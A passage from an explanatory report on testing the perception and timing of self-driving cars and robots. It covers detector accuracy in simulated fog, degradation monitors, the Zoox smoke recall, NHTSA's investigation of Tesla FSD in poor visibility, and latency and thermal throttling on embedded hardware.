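Panwar and colleagues provide the data for such a curve. They used the driving simulator CARLA to produce each scene in clear air and at three fog densities. For the camera test, they trained a standard detector, YOLOv8-m, on clear images and ran it on 7,188 images at each density. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. They also trained a separate detector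 on each density of fog.

| Visibility | Extinction coefficient (per metre) | Trained on clear images: mAP | Trained on clear images: vehicles found | Trained on the same fog: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0.692 | 62% | – |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 0.561 | 56% | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 0.459 | 44% | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 0.272 | 25% | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 19%, 34% and 61% of its clear-air score as visibility fell. The score drops much faster between 100 m and 50 m of visibility than at longer distances. When plotted against the extinction coefficient, however, the decline is close to a straight line, with a loss of 0.06 to 0.09 for each increase of 0.01 per metre. A loss that looks sudden can therefore be partly due to the choice of axis, though four points are too few to rule out a sharper drop between them.

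Training on fog recovered nearly all of the loss in these tests, and the fog-trained detector beat the clear-air score at 100 m. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog washes out the background and makes the vehicles easier to pick out. Real fog is seldom so uniform, and each detector had the advantage of being tested only on the density it was trained for.

The 7,188 images also cover only about 18 scenes, because two cameras recorded each 20-second scene at ten frames a second. The simulation contains no pedestrians or cyclists. The score includes vehicles up to 100 m away, so at 50 m visibility part of the drop in score comes from vehicles too far away for any camera to detect. The share of vehicles detected within 43.3 m would be more useful for a braking test.

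In a separate lidar test, Panwar and colleagues scored detectors only within 40 m, because there was little to detect beyond that in the densest fog. A detector trained on light fog scored 0.913 at 165 m visibility, 0.888 at 100 m and 0.755 at 50 m, on about 20 scenes per density. Training on a mix of densities, with a similar number of scenes, raised the score at 50 m visibility to 0.783. The rest of the gap is harder to close because the lidar returns are missing. These scores are higher than the camera's, but they cover a smaller area and come from detectors that had been trained on fog, so they do not show that lidar copes better.

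Fog barely affects radar, but when Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that used both cameras and lidar, its score rose by only about 0.01, however thick the fog was. The simulated radar faced forwards and covered fewer than half of the vehicles. The team also trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of such a small gain.

Severity names don't help much in comparing studies. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) calls a coefficient of 0.06 moderate, while Panwar and colleagues call it dense. The thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, an older synthetic dataset, has a coefficient of 0.02, which is close to what Panwar and colleagues call light. A test report should give the coefficient itself.

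Averaging scores across severities can hide a failure at one of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C (2019) made corruption tests common for image classifiers by applying 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and artificial frost, at five severities each and combining the results into one score. Suppose one detector finds 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70% of objects at five increasing severities of rain, and another finds 92%, 92%, 91%, 90% and 35%. Both average 80%, but the second is better in all but the heaviest rain, where it misses most objects. A maker could still use it safely if the car reliably stops before the rain gets that heavy, but nobody could tell from the average that the car needs to stop.

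An average across corruptions can also hide a poor result on one of them. A detector that scores 90% on fourteen corruptions and 20% in low sun averages 85%.

### Does synthetic fog predict real fog?

All the losses in the table come from simulated fog. Panwar and colleagues advise validating such results on real measurements before applying them to real fog. Possenti and colleagues leave a quantitative comparison with real rain and snow to future work.

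*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) tests the realism of synthetic fog in two ways. In the first test, people compared pairs of foggy images made from the same clear photograph. One image came from the study's own method, Clear2Fog, and the other from Multifog KITTI, a collection of 7,481 images with visibilities from 20 to 80 m. People preferred Clear2Fog, especially in the sky and the far distance. The second test was a detection experiment with a baseline that used only real data.

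The preference result is weak evidence for a safety test, because people can prefer images that are unsuitable for testing a detector. Panwar and colleagues found a similar mismatch between image quality and detection when they tried to remove fog from images. A neural network they had tuned on their own data restored images far closer to the clear originals than a simple contrast method from 2009 did, but the detector did no better on them. A real-only baseline is more relevant, but it mainly shows whether synthetic images help with training. A tester needs to know whether a detector loses as much accuracy in synthetic fog as in real fog of the same density.

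To compare synthetic fog with real fog, testers could park a car in front of dummies at known distances, next to a visibility meter, and record them in clear air and later in natural fog under similar light. They would then add synthetic fog of the same density as the natural fog to the clear recording and run the same detector on both foggy versions. If the detector missed 40% of the dummies in real fog and 25% in synthetic fog, the synthetic test would be too easy at that density. Until a maker has done this for its own sensors, synthetic tests are best for comparing detectors and finding weak spots, and the maker should not base its declared operating conditions on a synthetic pass at 50 m visibility.

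### Choosing which combinations to test

Low sun, a scratched lens and a hot camera can affect a car at the same time, and testers cannot try every combination. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a systematic way to choose which combinations to test. It is a position paper that works through an example for a car's camera but reports no experiment.

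Experts first list the factors that can degrade the image and give each a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for lens scratches. They also note which factors tend to occur together. They then build a grid with one row for each possible combination of states, and each row becomes part of a safety requirement. For example, when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all the conditions in a given row. Testers can count the rows they have covered and see which ones still lack evidence.

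The example has 22 factors in five types: manufacturing differences, change over time, usage, environment and interactions with the rest of the car. The grids for these types have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. The total is manageable only because each grid combines factors of one type; combining all five grids would give about 81 million rows. But lens scratches are in the usage grid and sensor saturation is in the environment grid, so no row combines a scratched lens with blinding sun, even though scratches spread glare across a picture.

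Pairwise testing, a common technique in software, is a compromise in which testers choose a set of combinations that includes every pair of states at least once. For 22 factors with two or three states each, a few dozen tests are usually enough. These tests would include scratches with glare but could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, so testers should add any combination of three that they have reason to suspect could cause a failure.

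The example grids also list only saturation, temperature and low light as environment factors, leaving out fog, rain and snow. Their suggested states for scratches depend on the detector. "Low" means the AI can tolerate the scratches and "high" means they impair detection, so a requirement to detect pedestrians when scratches are "high" contradicts itself. Testers should define each state by something they can measure without running the detector, such as the share of the lens that is scratched. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave ranking the rows by importance to future work, so makers have to decide which rows are likely or dangerous enough to test first.

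### Zoox's recall over smoke

On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, drove into the scene of an active fire. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. Zoox described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and no cones closed it off. The vehicle entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and first responders put cones across two of the three through-lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

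Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. It released an update on 15 July, 25 days after the event. Zoox had investigated the root cause, but in its filing it left the field for the cause blank and did not identify which sensors the smoke affected or how it tested the update.

Smoke particles are mostly smaller than fog droplets. A dense plume can block the view of cameras and lidar while radar waves pass through. It also has an edge with clear air in front of it, which a lidar may report as a surface, so the uniform fog in the simulations above would be a poor substitute in a test. If the software treats every such surface as solid, the car will brake for steam from a manhole. If it ignores them all, the car may drive into smoke with firefighters behind it. A useful test needs both steam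 and smoke plumes, with and without people and vehicles inside.

Possenti and colleagues list smoke with dust and debris among the environmental faults, so a tester who started from their taxonomy would have had it on the list. Combining smoke with a fire scene that has no cones is harder. Zoox described the June event as the only one of its kind it had experienced. But Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the company announced the recall, the top US auto-safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with law enforcement and other first responders. A city fleet should expect to encounter fires, even though they are rare on any one street.

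## Can the system tell when its sensors are no longer good enough?

A car whose sensors perform badly in heavy rain can still be safe if it detects the problem in time and slows down or stops. Degradation detection means recognising when sensing has become too poor to rely on. This is hard because the device has to assess its sensors mainly from the data they supply.

### Signs of poor sensing

Some sensors can test themselves. A camera can number its images so that the computer can detect a lost or frozen one, and a lidar can measure its laser's power with an internal detector. Some radars and lidars also check for the strong, very close reflection that dirt on their cover produces. Self-tests are good at finding malfunctions, but they may find nothing wrong in fog, because the sensor is still working as specified.

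Image-quality measures are simple statistics of the picture, such as average brightness, contrast, the share of pixels at their maximum value, and sharpness, which depends on how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ. Fog and low sun change these measures, but so does the scene. An empty concrete road under an overcast sky has little contrast even in clear air.

A device with several sensors can compare their readings. If the radar tracks a car 60 m ahead and the camera shows an empty lane, at least one is wrong, although the comparison can't show which. Radar ghosts cause such disagreements even in good weather. But dense fog can blind a camera and a lidar together, and the comparison will then detect no fault because both show an empty road.

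Engineers can also estimate how uncertain the model's outputs are. One method is to train several copies of the model from different random starting points and treat differences between their outputs as a warning. Another method, which needs less computation, uses the confidence score that the detector already gives each object.

An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. It finds unusual images, which are not necessarily poor ones. Fresh snow in bright, clear air is unusual for a model trained in Arizona, but a camera can still capture clear images of it. Night images are often poor, but the detector may not flag them if the training set contains many of them.

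### Confident answers and silent misses

A model's confidence can stay high on bad input because of how it learns. Many detectors turn an internal score s into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Training raises s for the pedestrians in the training images and lowers it for everything else in them. It doesn't teach the model to lower s for pictures unlike any of those images. If a patch of glare raises s from 2 to 4, the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98 even though the picture has got worse. Several copies of the model can make the same mistake because they learned from the same images.

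Confidence scores also don't reveal missed objects, because the detector scores only the objects it reports, and a blinded camera can produce the same output as an empty road. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, call missed objects "silent" for this reason. When a detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, another sensor can check that spot, but nothing prompts a check when the detector misses a real one. Software that tracks objects from image to image can detect when one disappears, but only if the detector had already reported it.

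Checking only what a detector reports can make it look excellent even when it misses many of the pedestrians present. In the same paper, the team from the German Aerospace Center trained a standard detector, YOLOv11, to find pedestrians and ignored any detection with a confidence below 0.7. On average per image, 99.6% of the reported pedestrians were real, but the detector found only 42.8% of those present. The strict threshold accounts for some of the misses.

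### An experiment on image quality

Kees and colleagues built a monitor that judges the image without using the detector's answer. It calculates 12 statistics for each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the shares of overexposed and underexposed pixels. A small neural network called a normalizing flow then estimates how typical that combination is of the training data. The network learns a reversible transformation that turns the statistics of the training images into a simple bell-shaped distribution. The typicality score is the log-likelihood

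L = log|det J| − ½‖z‖² − (d/2) log 2π

where z is the transformed list of statistics, d is its length (12 here) and J is the matrix of the transformation's derivatives. The second term falls as z moves away from the centre of the bell. The first corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around that image. A low L means that the training data contained few images with similar statistics.

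The team trained the monitor on BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 images from US roads, then compared 100 random images from each of three sources. Unseen BDD100k images scored high. Images from European roads had a wider spread, with many similar to the US ones and some very different. Images from the simulator CARLA barely overlapped with the real ones. This is a problem for testers because a monitor trained on real images may raise the alarm throughout a simulated drive, even when the simulated weather is clear.

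In the next experiment, the researchers altered five images with six artificial faults: darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a defective rolling shutter that shifts rows of pixels sideways. They applied each fault at ten intensities and repeated each alteration ten times. All six faults lowered L, though at very different rates, and the scores generally became more scattered as the faults got worse. When the researchers replaced the 12 statistics with features from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, the monitor could not reliably detect any of the six faults. Such networks learn to recognise a car whether or not the picture is noisy, so they discard much of the information that a quality monitor needs.

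Image quality also tracked the detector's performance, which matters more for safety. The detector missed more pedestrians in images with a low L. Kees and colleagues used this to adjust the confidence threshold for each image:

threshold = ½ tanh(0.15(L − 33)) + ½, up to a maximum of 0.7

At L = 33 the threshold is 0.5, and at L = 23 it is about 0.05, so the detector reports almost anything that might be a person. The average share of pedestrians found rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the share of reports that were correct fell from 99.6% to 98.4%. With a second detector, DETR, the share of pedestrians found rose from 60.5% to 62.7%, and the share of correct reports fell from 36.6% to 34.9%. The only comparison is with a fixed threshold of 0.7. Lowering that threshold for every image would also have found more pedestrians, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the monitor.

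The experiment does not show how well the monitor would work as an alarm. The value of 33 is roughly the median L of the training images, so about half of ordinary images fall below it. That may be acceptable if the detector only becomes more cautious, but a warning light set at the same level would be on about half the time. The experiment also used only five altered images, and none of the faults was fog, rain or airborne dust.

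Whole-image statistics can also miss a small obstruction, and Kees and colleagues plan to examine smaller regions. A pedestrian 43 m away fills about 0.06% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image with a 60-degree field of view. A smear ten times that size could hide the person completely and change the average brightness by less than 1% of its full range.

### Measuring the alarm

To test degradation detection, engineers first have to define "too poor to rely on" without using the monitor itself. One workable definition comes from the stopping distance. The car in the first section needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, so its sensing is inadequate at that speed if the detector can't reliably find a dummy at 43.3 m. Testers can then place dummies in fog or against low sun, record when the detector stops finding them, and compare that moment with the alarm. Four measures describe the result:

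- **Missed degradations:** the share of periods with inadequate sensing in which the system gives no alarm.
- **False alarms:** the share of periods with adequate sensing in which it gives one, or the number of false alarms per hour.
- **Time to detect:** the delay between sensing becoming inadequate and the system recognising it.
- **Time left to act:** the time between the alert and the last moment at which braking can still prevent a crash.

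A maker can nearly always reduce missed degradations by accepting more false alarms. Suppose a monitor gives each ten-second clip a quality score from 0 to 100, and testers run it on 100 clips with inadequate sensing and 900 with adequate sensing. These figures are illustrative:

| Alarm if the score is below | Degradations missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Share of alarms that are genuine |
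|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 9 (1%) | 87% |
| 40 | 15 | 45 (5%) | 65% |
| 60 | 4 | 180 (20%) | 35% |

The last column makes the monitor look better than it is, because one in ten test clips is degraded. If only one clip in a thousand is degraded on the road, an alarm level of 40 produces about 5,000 false alarms for every 85 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms are genuine. The driver would get about 18 false alarms an hour and would soon ignore them. The false-alarm test therefore needs many harmless but unusual scenes, such as tunnels, snowfields and empty desert roads.

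Designers can remove many false alarms by having the system warn only after the score has stayed low for some time, but this delays the warning. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s enters a dust cloud 150 m before a stopped truck. If the system takes 1.5 s to recognise the dust and another 0.5 s to alert the driver, the car is 110 m from the truck when the alert comes. Braking takes 33.3 m, so the driver has 3.8 s to start braking. A driver who needs 2.5 s to look up, understand and start braking will stop in time. If the system takes 3 s to recognise the dust, the driver has only 2.3 s, and the same driver hits the truck at about 23 km/h.

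### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

US regulators are examining these delays in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By the end of the first stage, on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

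NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges that the degradation detection system in Tesla's FSD fails to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes it had reviewed, the agency found that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the agency is right, FSD also failed to detect in those crashes that its cameras were impaired, and it gave the driver no warning of either failure.

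Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not that it would have prevented them.

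Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA has little public information about how often FSD warned drivers in time. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The agency had also opened an audit in October 2025 because many Tesla crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

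The second stage, an engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. When it opened the analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to both the original and updated versions of the detection system, and added six recent incidents for analysis. According to Just Auto, the agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall.

### What the July letter demands

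On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The most useful one for testers splits the delay into separate intervals. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, Tesla has to give the time:

- from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it;
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
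- from first detection to any alert to the driver;
- from the alert to disengagement.

A single total would not show whether a late warning calls for a better monitor or different alert logic. The system might take three seconds to recognise dust, or it might recognise it in 0.2 s and then wait before alerting the driver. Tesla also has to list the conditions that FSD cannot recognise at all. For each crash, the agency wants the interval between the last visibility alert and the collision, which is the closest measure of the time the driver had to react.

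The agency also asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, along with the density of the fog where known. It could use these figures to calculate a safe speed. For example, a system that detected a stopped car 60 m away in fog could stop in time from at most 24 m/s (86 km/h), given the reaction time and braking assumed earlier. The speed would have to be lower if a supervising driver had to notice the danger and take over.

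NHTSA is also looking into the trade-off between missed degradations and false alarms, but no public answer exists yet. It asks for counts of correct and incorrect results from two versions of Tesla's visibility monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards.

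In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. A silent alert helps only once the driver looks at the screen, and drivers who trust the system too much may be slow to look. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, told Tesla in an email that a new FSD function might encourage overreliance and use by drowsy drivers. Tesla has since made driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, according to its version 15 release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The notes also list improved speed handling in bad weather.

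Tesla's answers on the intervals and detection distances were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight other requests, including those on crash details and false braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as under way. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no recall, closure or finding of a defect, so the defect is still only alleged.

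### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

The investigation has revived an older argument about Tesla's decision to remove radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued for using cameras alone. He wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", so cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on pure vision but said no such radar existed.

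Musk's argument about noise holds only if the software misjudges how much to trust each sensor. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car with a typical error of 1 m, a radar has a typical error of 3 m, and the two errors are independent. A plain average of the two measurements has a typical error of 1.6 m, worse than the camera alone. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its squared error reduces this to 0.95 m, slightly less than the camera's error.

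The right weights also change with the weather. If fog increases the camera's error to 5 m and the software keeps its clear-weather weights, the combined error is about 4.5 m, compared with 2.6 m if the weights are updated. A car with radar therefore still needs to detect when its camera has degraded, so that it can rely more on the radar. A Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke even though it had lidar and radar as well as cameras.

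Weighted averages don't help when only one sensor reports an object. If the car brakes for everything the radar reports, it will brake for objects that aren't there, but if it brakes only when the camera also detects the object, the radar can't make up for what the camera misses. Tesla's concern about false braking is reasonable, especially for older radars that could not easily distinguish a stopped car from an overhead bridge.

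The main argument for radar is that it can detect objects the cameras miss. The same fog or dust can degrade several of a car's cameras at once, so comparing their images may not reveal the problem. Radar still works in those conditions, and if it detects something in a lane that looks empty to the cameras, the car has a reason to slow down. Lidar helps most in the dark, and often in low sun, but less in fog. Electrek adds that high-resolution radar is now widely available, which weakens Musk's reason for leaving it out. It is less certain how much radar helps, since it added very little in Panwar and colleagues' simulated fog.

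Tesla's alternative is to improve the cameras. It said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the model reads the sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail that processing throws away. Reading raw values could not recover detail from saturated pixels, or restore contrast that fog removed before the light reached the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars with the feature.

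NHTSA has also asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it believes bears on Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek argues that the document "almost certainly" shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss, but Electrek has not seen it, and the title is poor evidence of a test result. The most useful records would be tests of the same cars in the same fog and glare, with and without radar, that report both missed degradations and false braking.

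## Does the system respond in time on its own hardware?

A correct answer can come too late to be useful. The delay depends on the device's computer, what else that computer is doing and how hot it is, so engineers have to measure the delay on the device itself. They first need a deadline to compare it with, which comes from the physical task.

### From stopping distance to a latency budget

Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the longest reaction time a car can afford:

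t = (D − v²/2a)/v

where D is the distance at which the car first detects the obstacle. For the car in the first section, D is 43.3 m, v is 20 m/s and a is 6 m/s², so t is 0.5 s. If fog shortens D to 40 m, t falls to 0.33 s. On a slippery road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², braking alone takes 50 m, so no computer is fast enough and the car has to drive more slowly.

Engineers then divide the 0.5 s among the stages between the event and the physical response. The sum of the stages is the end-to-end latency, and the division is called a latency budget. These figures are illustrative:

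| Stage | Cool computer | Hot computer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure and readout | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Transfer to the computer | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Inference (running the model) | 60 ms | 150 ms |
| Tracking across several images | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Planning | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Brake actuation | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 460 ms | 550 ms |

The car has 40 ms to spare when its computer is cool. When the computer is hot, the car misses the deadline by 50 ms, travels 1 m further and hits the obstacle at about 12 km/h.

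Both totals are optimistic because they assume that the obstacle appears just as an exposure begins. At 20 images a second, it can appear nearly 50 ms before the next exposure, and that delay is longer than the time to spare. Tracking may also take longer on the hot computer, because it needs several results from the model and they arrive less often.

A driving model's performance can drop abruptly as the delay grows. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), models completed at least 92% of their routes with up to 100 ms of added delay, but at most 8% with 200 ms.

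### Why the average misleads

Suppose a model takes 60 ms for each of 999 images and 500 ms for the thousandth. The average is 60.4 ms, and the 99th percentile, the time that 99% of images stay within, is 60 ms. But at 20 images a second, an image takes 500 ms about every 50 s, or nearly 600 times in an eight-hour day.

Most of these overruns do no harm because nothing is in the car's way at that moment. But a crowded crossing can give the software more work, so overruns may be more common when the car most needs a quick answer.

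Testers also need enough measurements to see rare overruns. If overruns are independent and happen on one image in a thousand, testing about 3,000 images gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Jitter, stale data and misaligned clocks

Latency is the delay, and jitter is how much it varies from one image to the next. A steady delay of 100 ms is easier to handle than one that varies between 20 and 180 ms, because the software can allow for how far everything moves in 100 ms. Irregular gaps between images also distort speed estimates. If a car ahead comes 1 m closer between two images, software that assumes a 50 ms gap calculates a closing speed of 20 m/s. If the gap was 60 ms, the true speed was 16.7 m/s.

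Data are stale when the newest measurement available is too old for the decision. Suppose images arrive every 50 ms and the model takes 150 ms to process each one. A program that handles every image in turn falls behind, and after 3 s it is working on an image that is 2 s old. Keeping only the newest image prevents this backlog, but the model skips two images out of three.

Clock misalignment is a mismatch between the time stamps of different sensors. If a radar's clock is 20 ms ahead of a camera's, a car approaching at 20 m/s appears at two distances 0.4 m apart, even if both sensors respond instantly. The clocks of the measuring equipment matter too. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports that synchronising two small computers over a network left an error that averaged 0.3 to 0.4 ms but sometimes reached 4 ms. Its new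 set-up uses GPS instead.

Repeating an old command can be more dangerous than planning from an old image. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a driving simulator in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*. When the car repeated its last command whenever a plan missed a 500 ms deadline, one model collided on 80–90% of routes. When the camera image froze for bursts of up to 1 or 3 s but the model kept replanning from the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed near their usual rate. These results are a good reason to have the controller follow a planned path using fresh position data. Frozen images are still unsafe, because they won't show a pedestrian who steps out during the freeze.

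### Competing programs in a test van

Programs on one computer compete for its processor, memory and graphics processor (GPU), which runs most of the model's arithmetic. Huang and colleagues measured the effect in an electric van with an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, by timing five driving models 200 times in each condition. The table gives the median inference time in milliseconds, with the 95th percentile in brackets for the van.

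| Model | Laboratory, same GPU model | Van, model alone | Van, as deployed | Van, all usual programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 | 947 (949) | 976 (981) | 1,133 (1,174) |
| ReCogDrive | 513 | 627 (643) | 741 (840) | 1,334 (1,497) |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 | 509 (515) | 598 (606) | 980 (1,051) |
| WAM-Flow | 781 | 900 (935) | 1,207 (1,262) | 2,657 (3,010) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 | 1,337 (2,289) | 2,014 (3,452) | 4,531 (7,490) |

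Three of the five models ran more than 10% slower in the van than in the laboratory, even with nothing else running on the GPU. Most of the slowdown in the last column came from three display programs, which the team closed for the deployed condition. No chip temperatures are given with the timings, so heat may explain some of the differences.

Each plan had to reach the van's controller within 1.2 s of the newest camera image used for it. While the van was driving, the median time from image to finished plan was 1.50 s, and the slowest 5% of plans took at least 1.55 s. DriveVA's inference took 1.03 s, and converting images and passing data between programs took about another 0.46 s. The van followed each plan until the next one arrived, so the image behind the current plan had a median age of 2.26 s.

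DriveVA and ReCogDrive both missed the 1.2 s deadline at the 95th percentile, and each completed none of its five trips on a 143 m route. Three models that met the deadline completed 14 of 15 trips. Lateness may not explain the failures, though. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 ms. Another model, LTF, completed all three trips when the team delayed its plans by an extra second, so that they were based on images about as old as DriveVA's. With 2 s of added delay, LTF failed both trips. The van drove at no more than 4 m/s on this route, so none of these limits would suit a car at 20 m/s.

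The operating system also adds delay, because it controls which program runs next. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* therefore separates the worst-case execution time (WCET), which concerns the code itself, from the worst-case response time, which also depends on scheduling. An overloaded computer can catch up by skipping late tasks. This greatly reduced the latency of one scheduler in *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026), but it only suits tasks whose results the car can do without.

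### Large models in robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 of these models on two small computers intended for robots, running each model in its own process. On one of the computers, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, median latency ranged from 77 ms for X-VLA to 6.3 s for VLA-0, and parameter count explained only 9% of the variation. VLA-0 was slow because it writes out its movements as 208 pieces of text, one after another.

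Response time can also depend on the input images. One version of the model MolmoAct2 had a median response time of 1,275 ms, and when it was run repeatedly on the same images, the 5th and 95th percentiles were only 10 ms apart. Across 24 moments of one task, in a slightly faster software configuration, the gap between its fastest and slowest responses was 122% of the median. A tester who timed it at only one moment would have concluded that its response time was almost constant.

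Many of these models produce a batch of movements at once. The model π0.5 takes 405 ms at the median (426 ms at the 95th percentile) to produce 50 movements, enough for 2.5 s at 20 movements a second. Xu and colleagues count it among the 10 of 19 configurations that keep up with the robot on the Jetson, meaning only that the robot doesn't run out of movements. If the robot carries out the whole batch, the last movement relies on an image nearly 3 s old, and a person may have reached into the robot's path since then.

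One remedy is to separate urgent outputs from slow ones. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) presents a drone model that produces a steering action in about 51 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, an older device, and takes 150 to 165 ms when it also describes the scene in words.

A system needs to be timed on its own hardware, even if its speed has been calculated from the chip's specifications. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates that π0, a predecessor of π0.5, can run 19 times a second on the Thor, or once every 53 ms. Xu and colleagues measured 405 ms for π0.5 with its ordinary software. They measured 44 ms on a smaller version of the task with specialised software and compressed weights, but compression can change the model's answers.

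### Heat and power limits

When a chip gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed to protect itself, which is called thermal throttling. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) put a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C and ran the language model Qwen3 8B on it for 150 minutes. After about 22 minutes, the chip reached 98.6 °C and cut its GPU clock by 6.7%. It cut the processor clock a minute and a half later and made further cuts after that. From 45 minutes onwards, the wait for the first piece of each answer was 2.43 times as long as before throttling, while the time for each later piece rose by only 11%.

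If the car's 60 ms inference time increased by the same factor of 2.43, it would reach 146 ms, close to the hot computer's figure in the budget above. A camera model may slow down by a different amount, so its maker has to measure it. A 20-minute test on that Jetson would have been too short, ending before the first clock cut. The clocks did not return to normal until the team restarted the equipment, so testers should also check that a device recovers after it cools.

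Whether the system responds in time depends heavily on the hardware and its cooling. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, started to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its speed. A separate AI chip doing the work under the same conditions stayed near 55 °C, and its speed hardly changed. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) reports that a lighter model in a ventilated enclosure did not throttle at 40 °C.

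Makers can avoid some throttling by running the chip more slowly from the start. In *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026), a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan throttled 1,823 times in 30 minutes. Capping its clock 25% lower reduced its frame rate by about 15% and its power use by about 26%. A steady 15% loss is easy to include in a latency budget. Lower power settings also slow the chip. The Jetson AGX Thor can run at 40 to 130 W, so a robot on a battery-saving setting may be much slower than it was in its maker's benchmark.

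### Estimating the worst case

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. Engineers can calculate it, measure it or estimate it statistically.

Static analysis calculates an upper bound on a program's running time without running it. A tool traces the possible paths through the code, given a limit on how many times each loop can repeat, and adds up the longest possible time along the slowest path. Many neural networks suit this method because they do the same operations for every image of a given size. But the tool also needs an accurate model of the processor's memory and scheduling. GPU makers seldom publish these details, and an error in the model can make the bound too low.

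The bound can also be too high to be useful. Suppose a program reads memory a million times, and each read takes 1 ns if the data are in the cache, a small fast memory, and 100 ns if they are not. If 99% of the reads find their data in the cache, they take about 2 ms in total. If the tool can't prove that any of them will, it has to report a bound of 100 ms.

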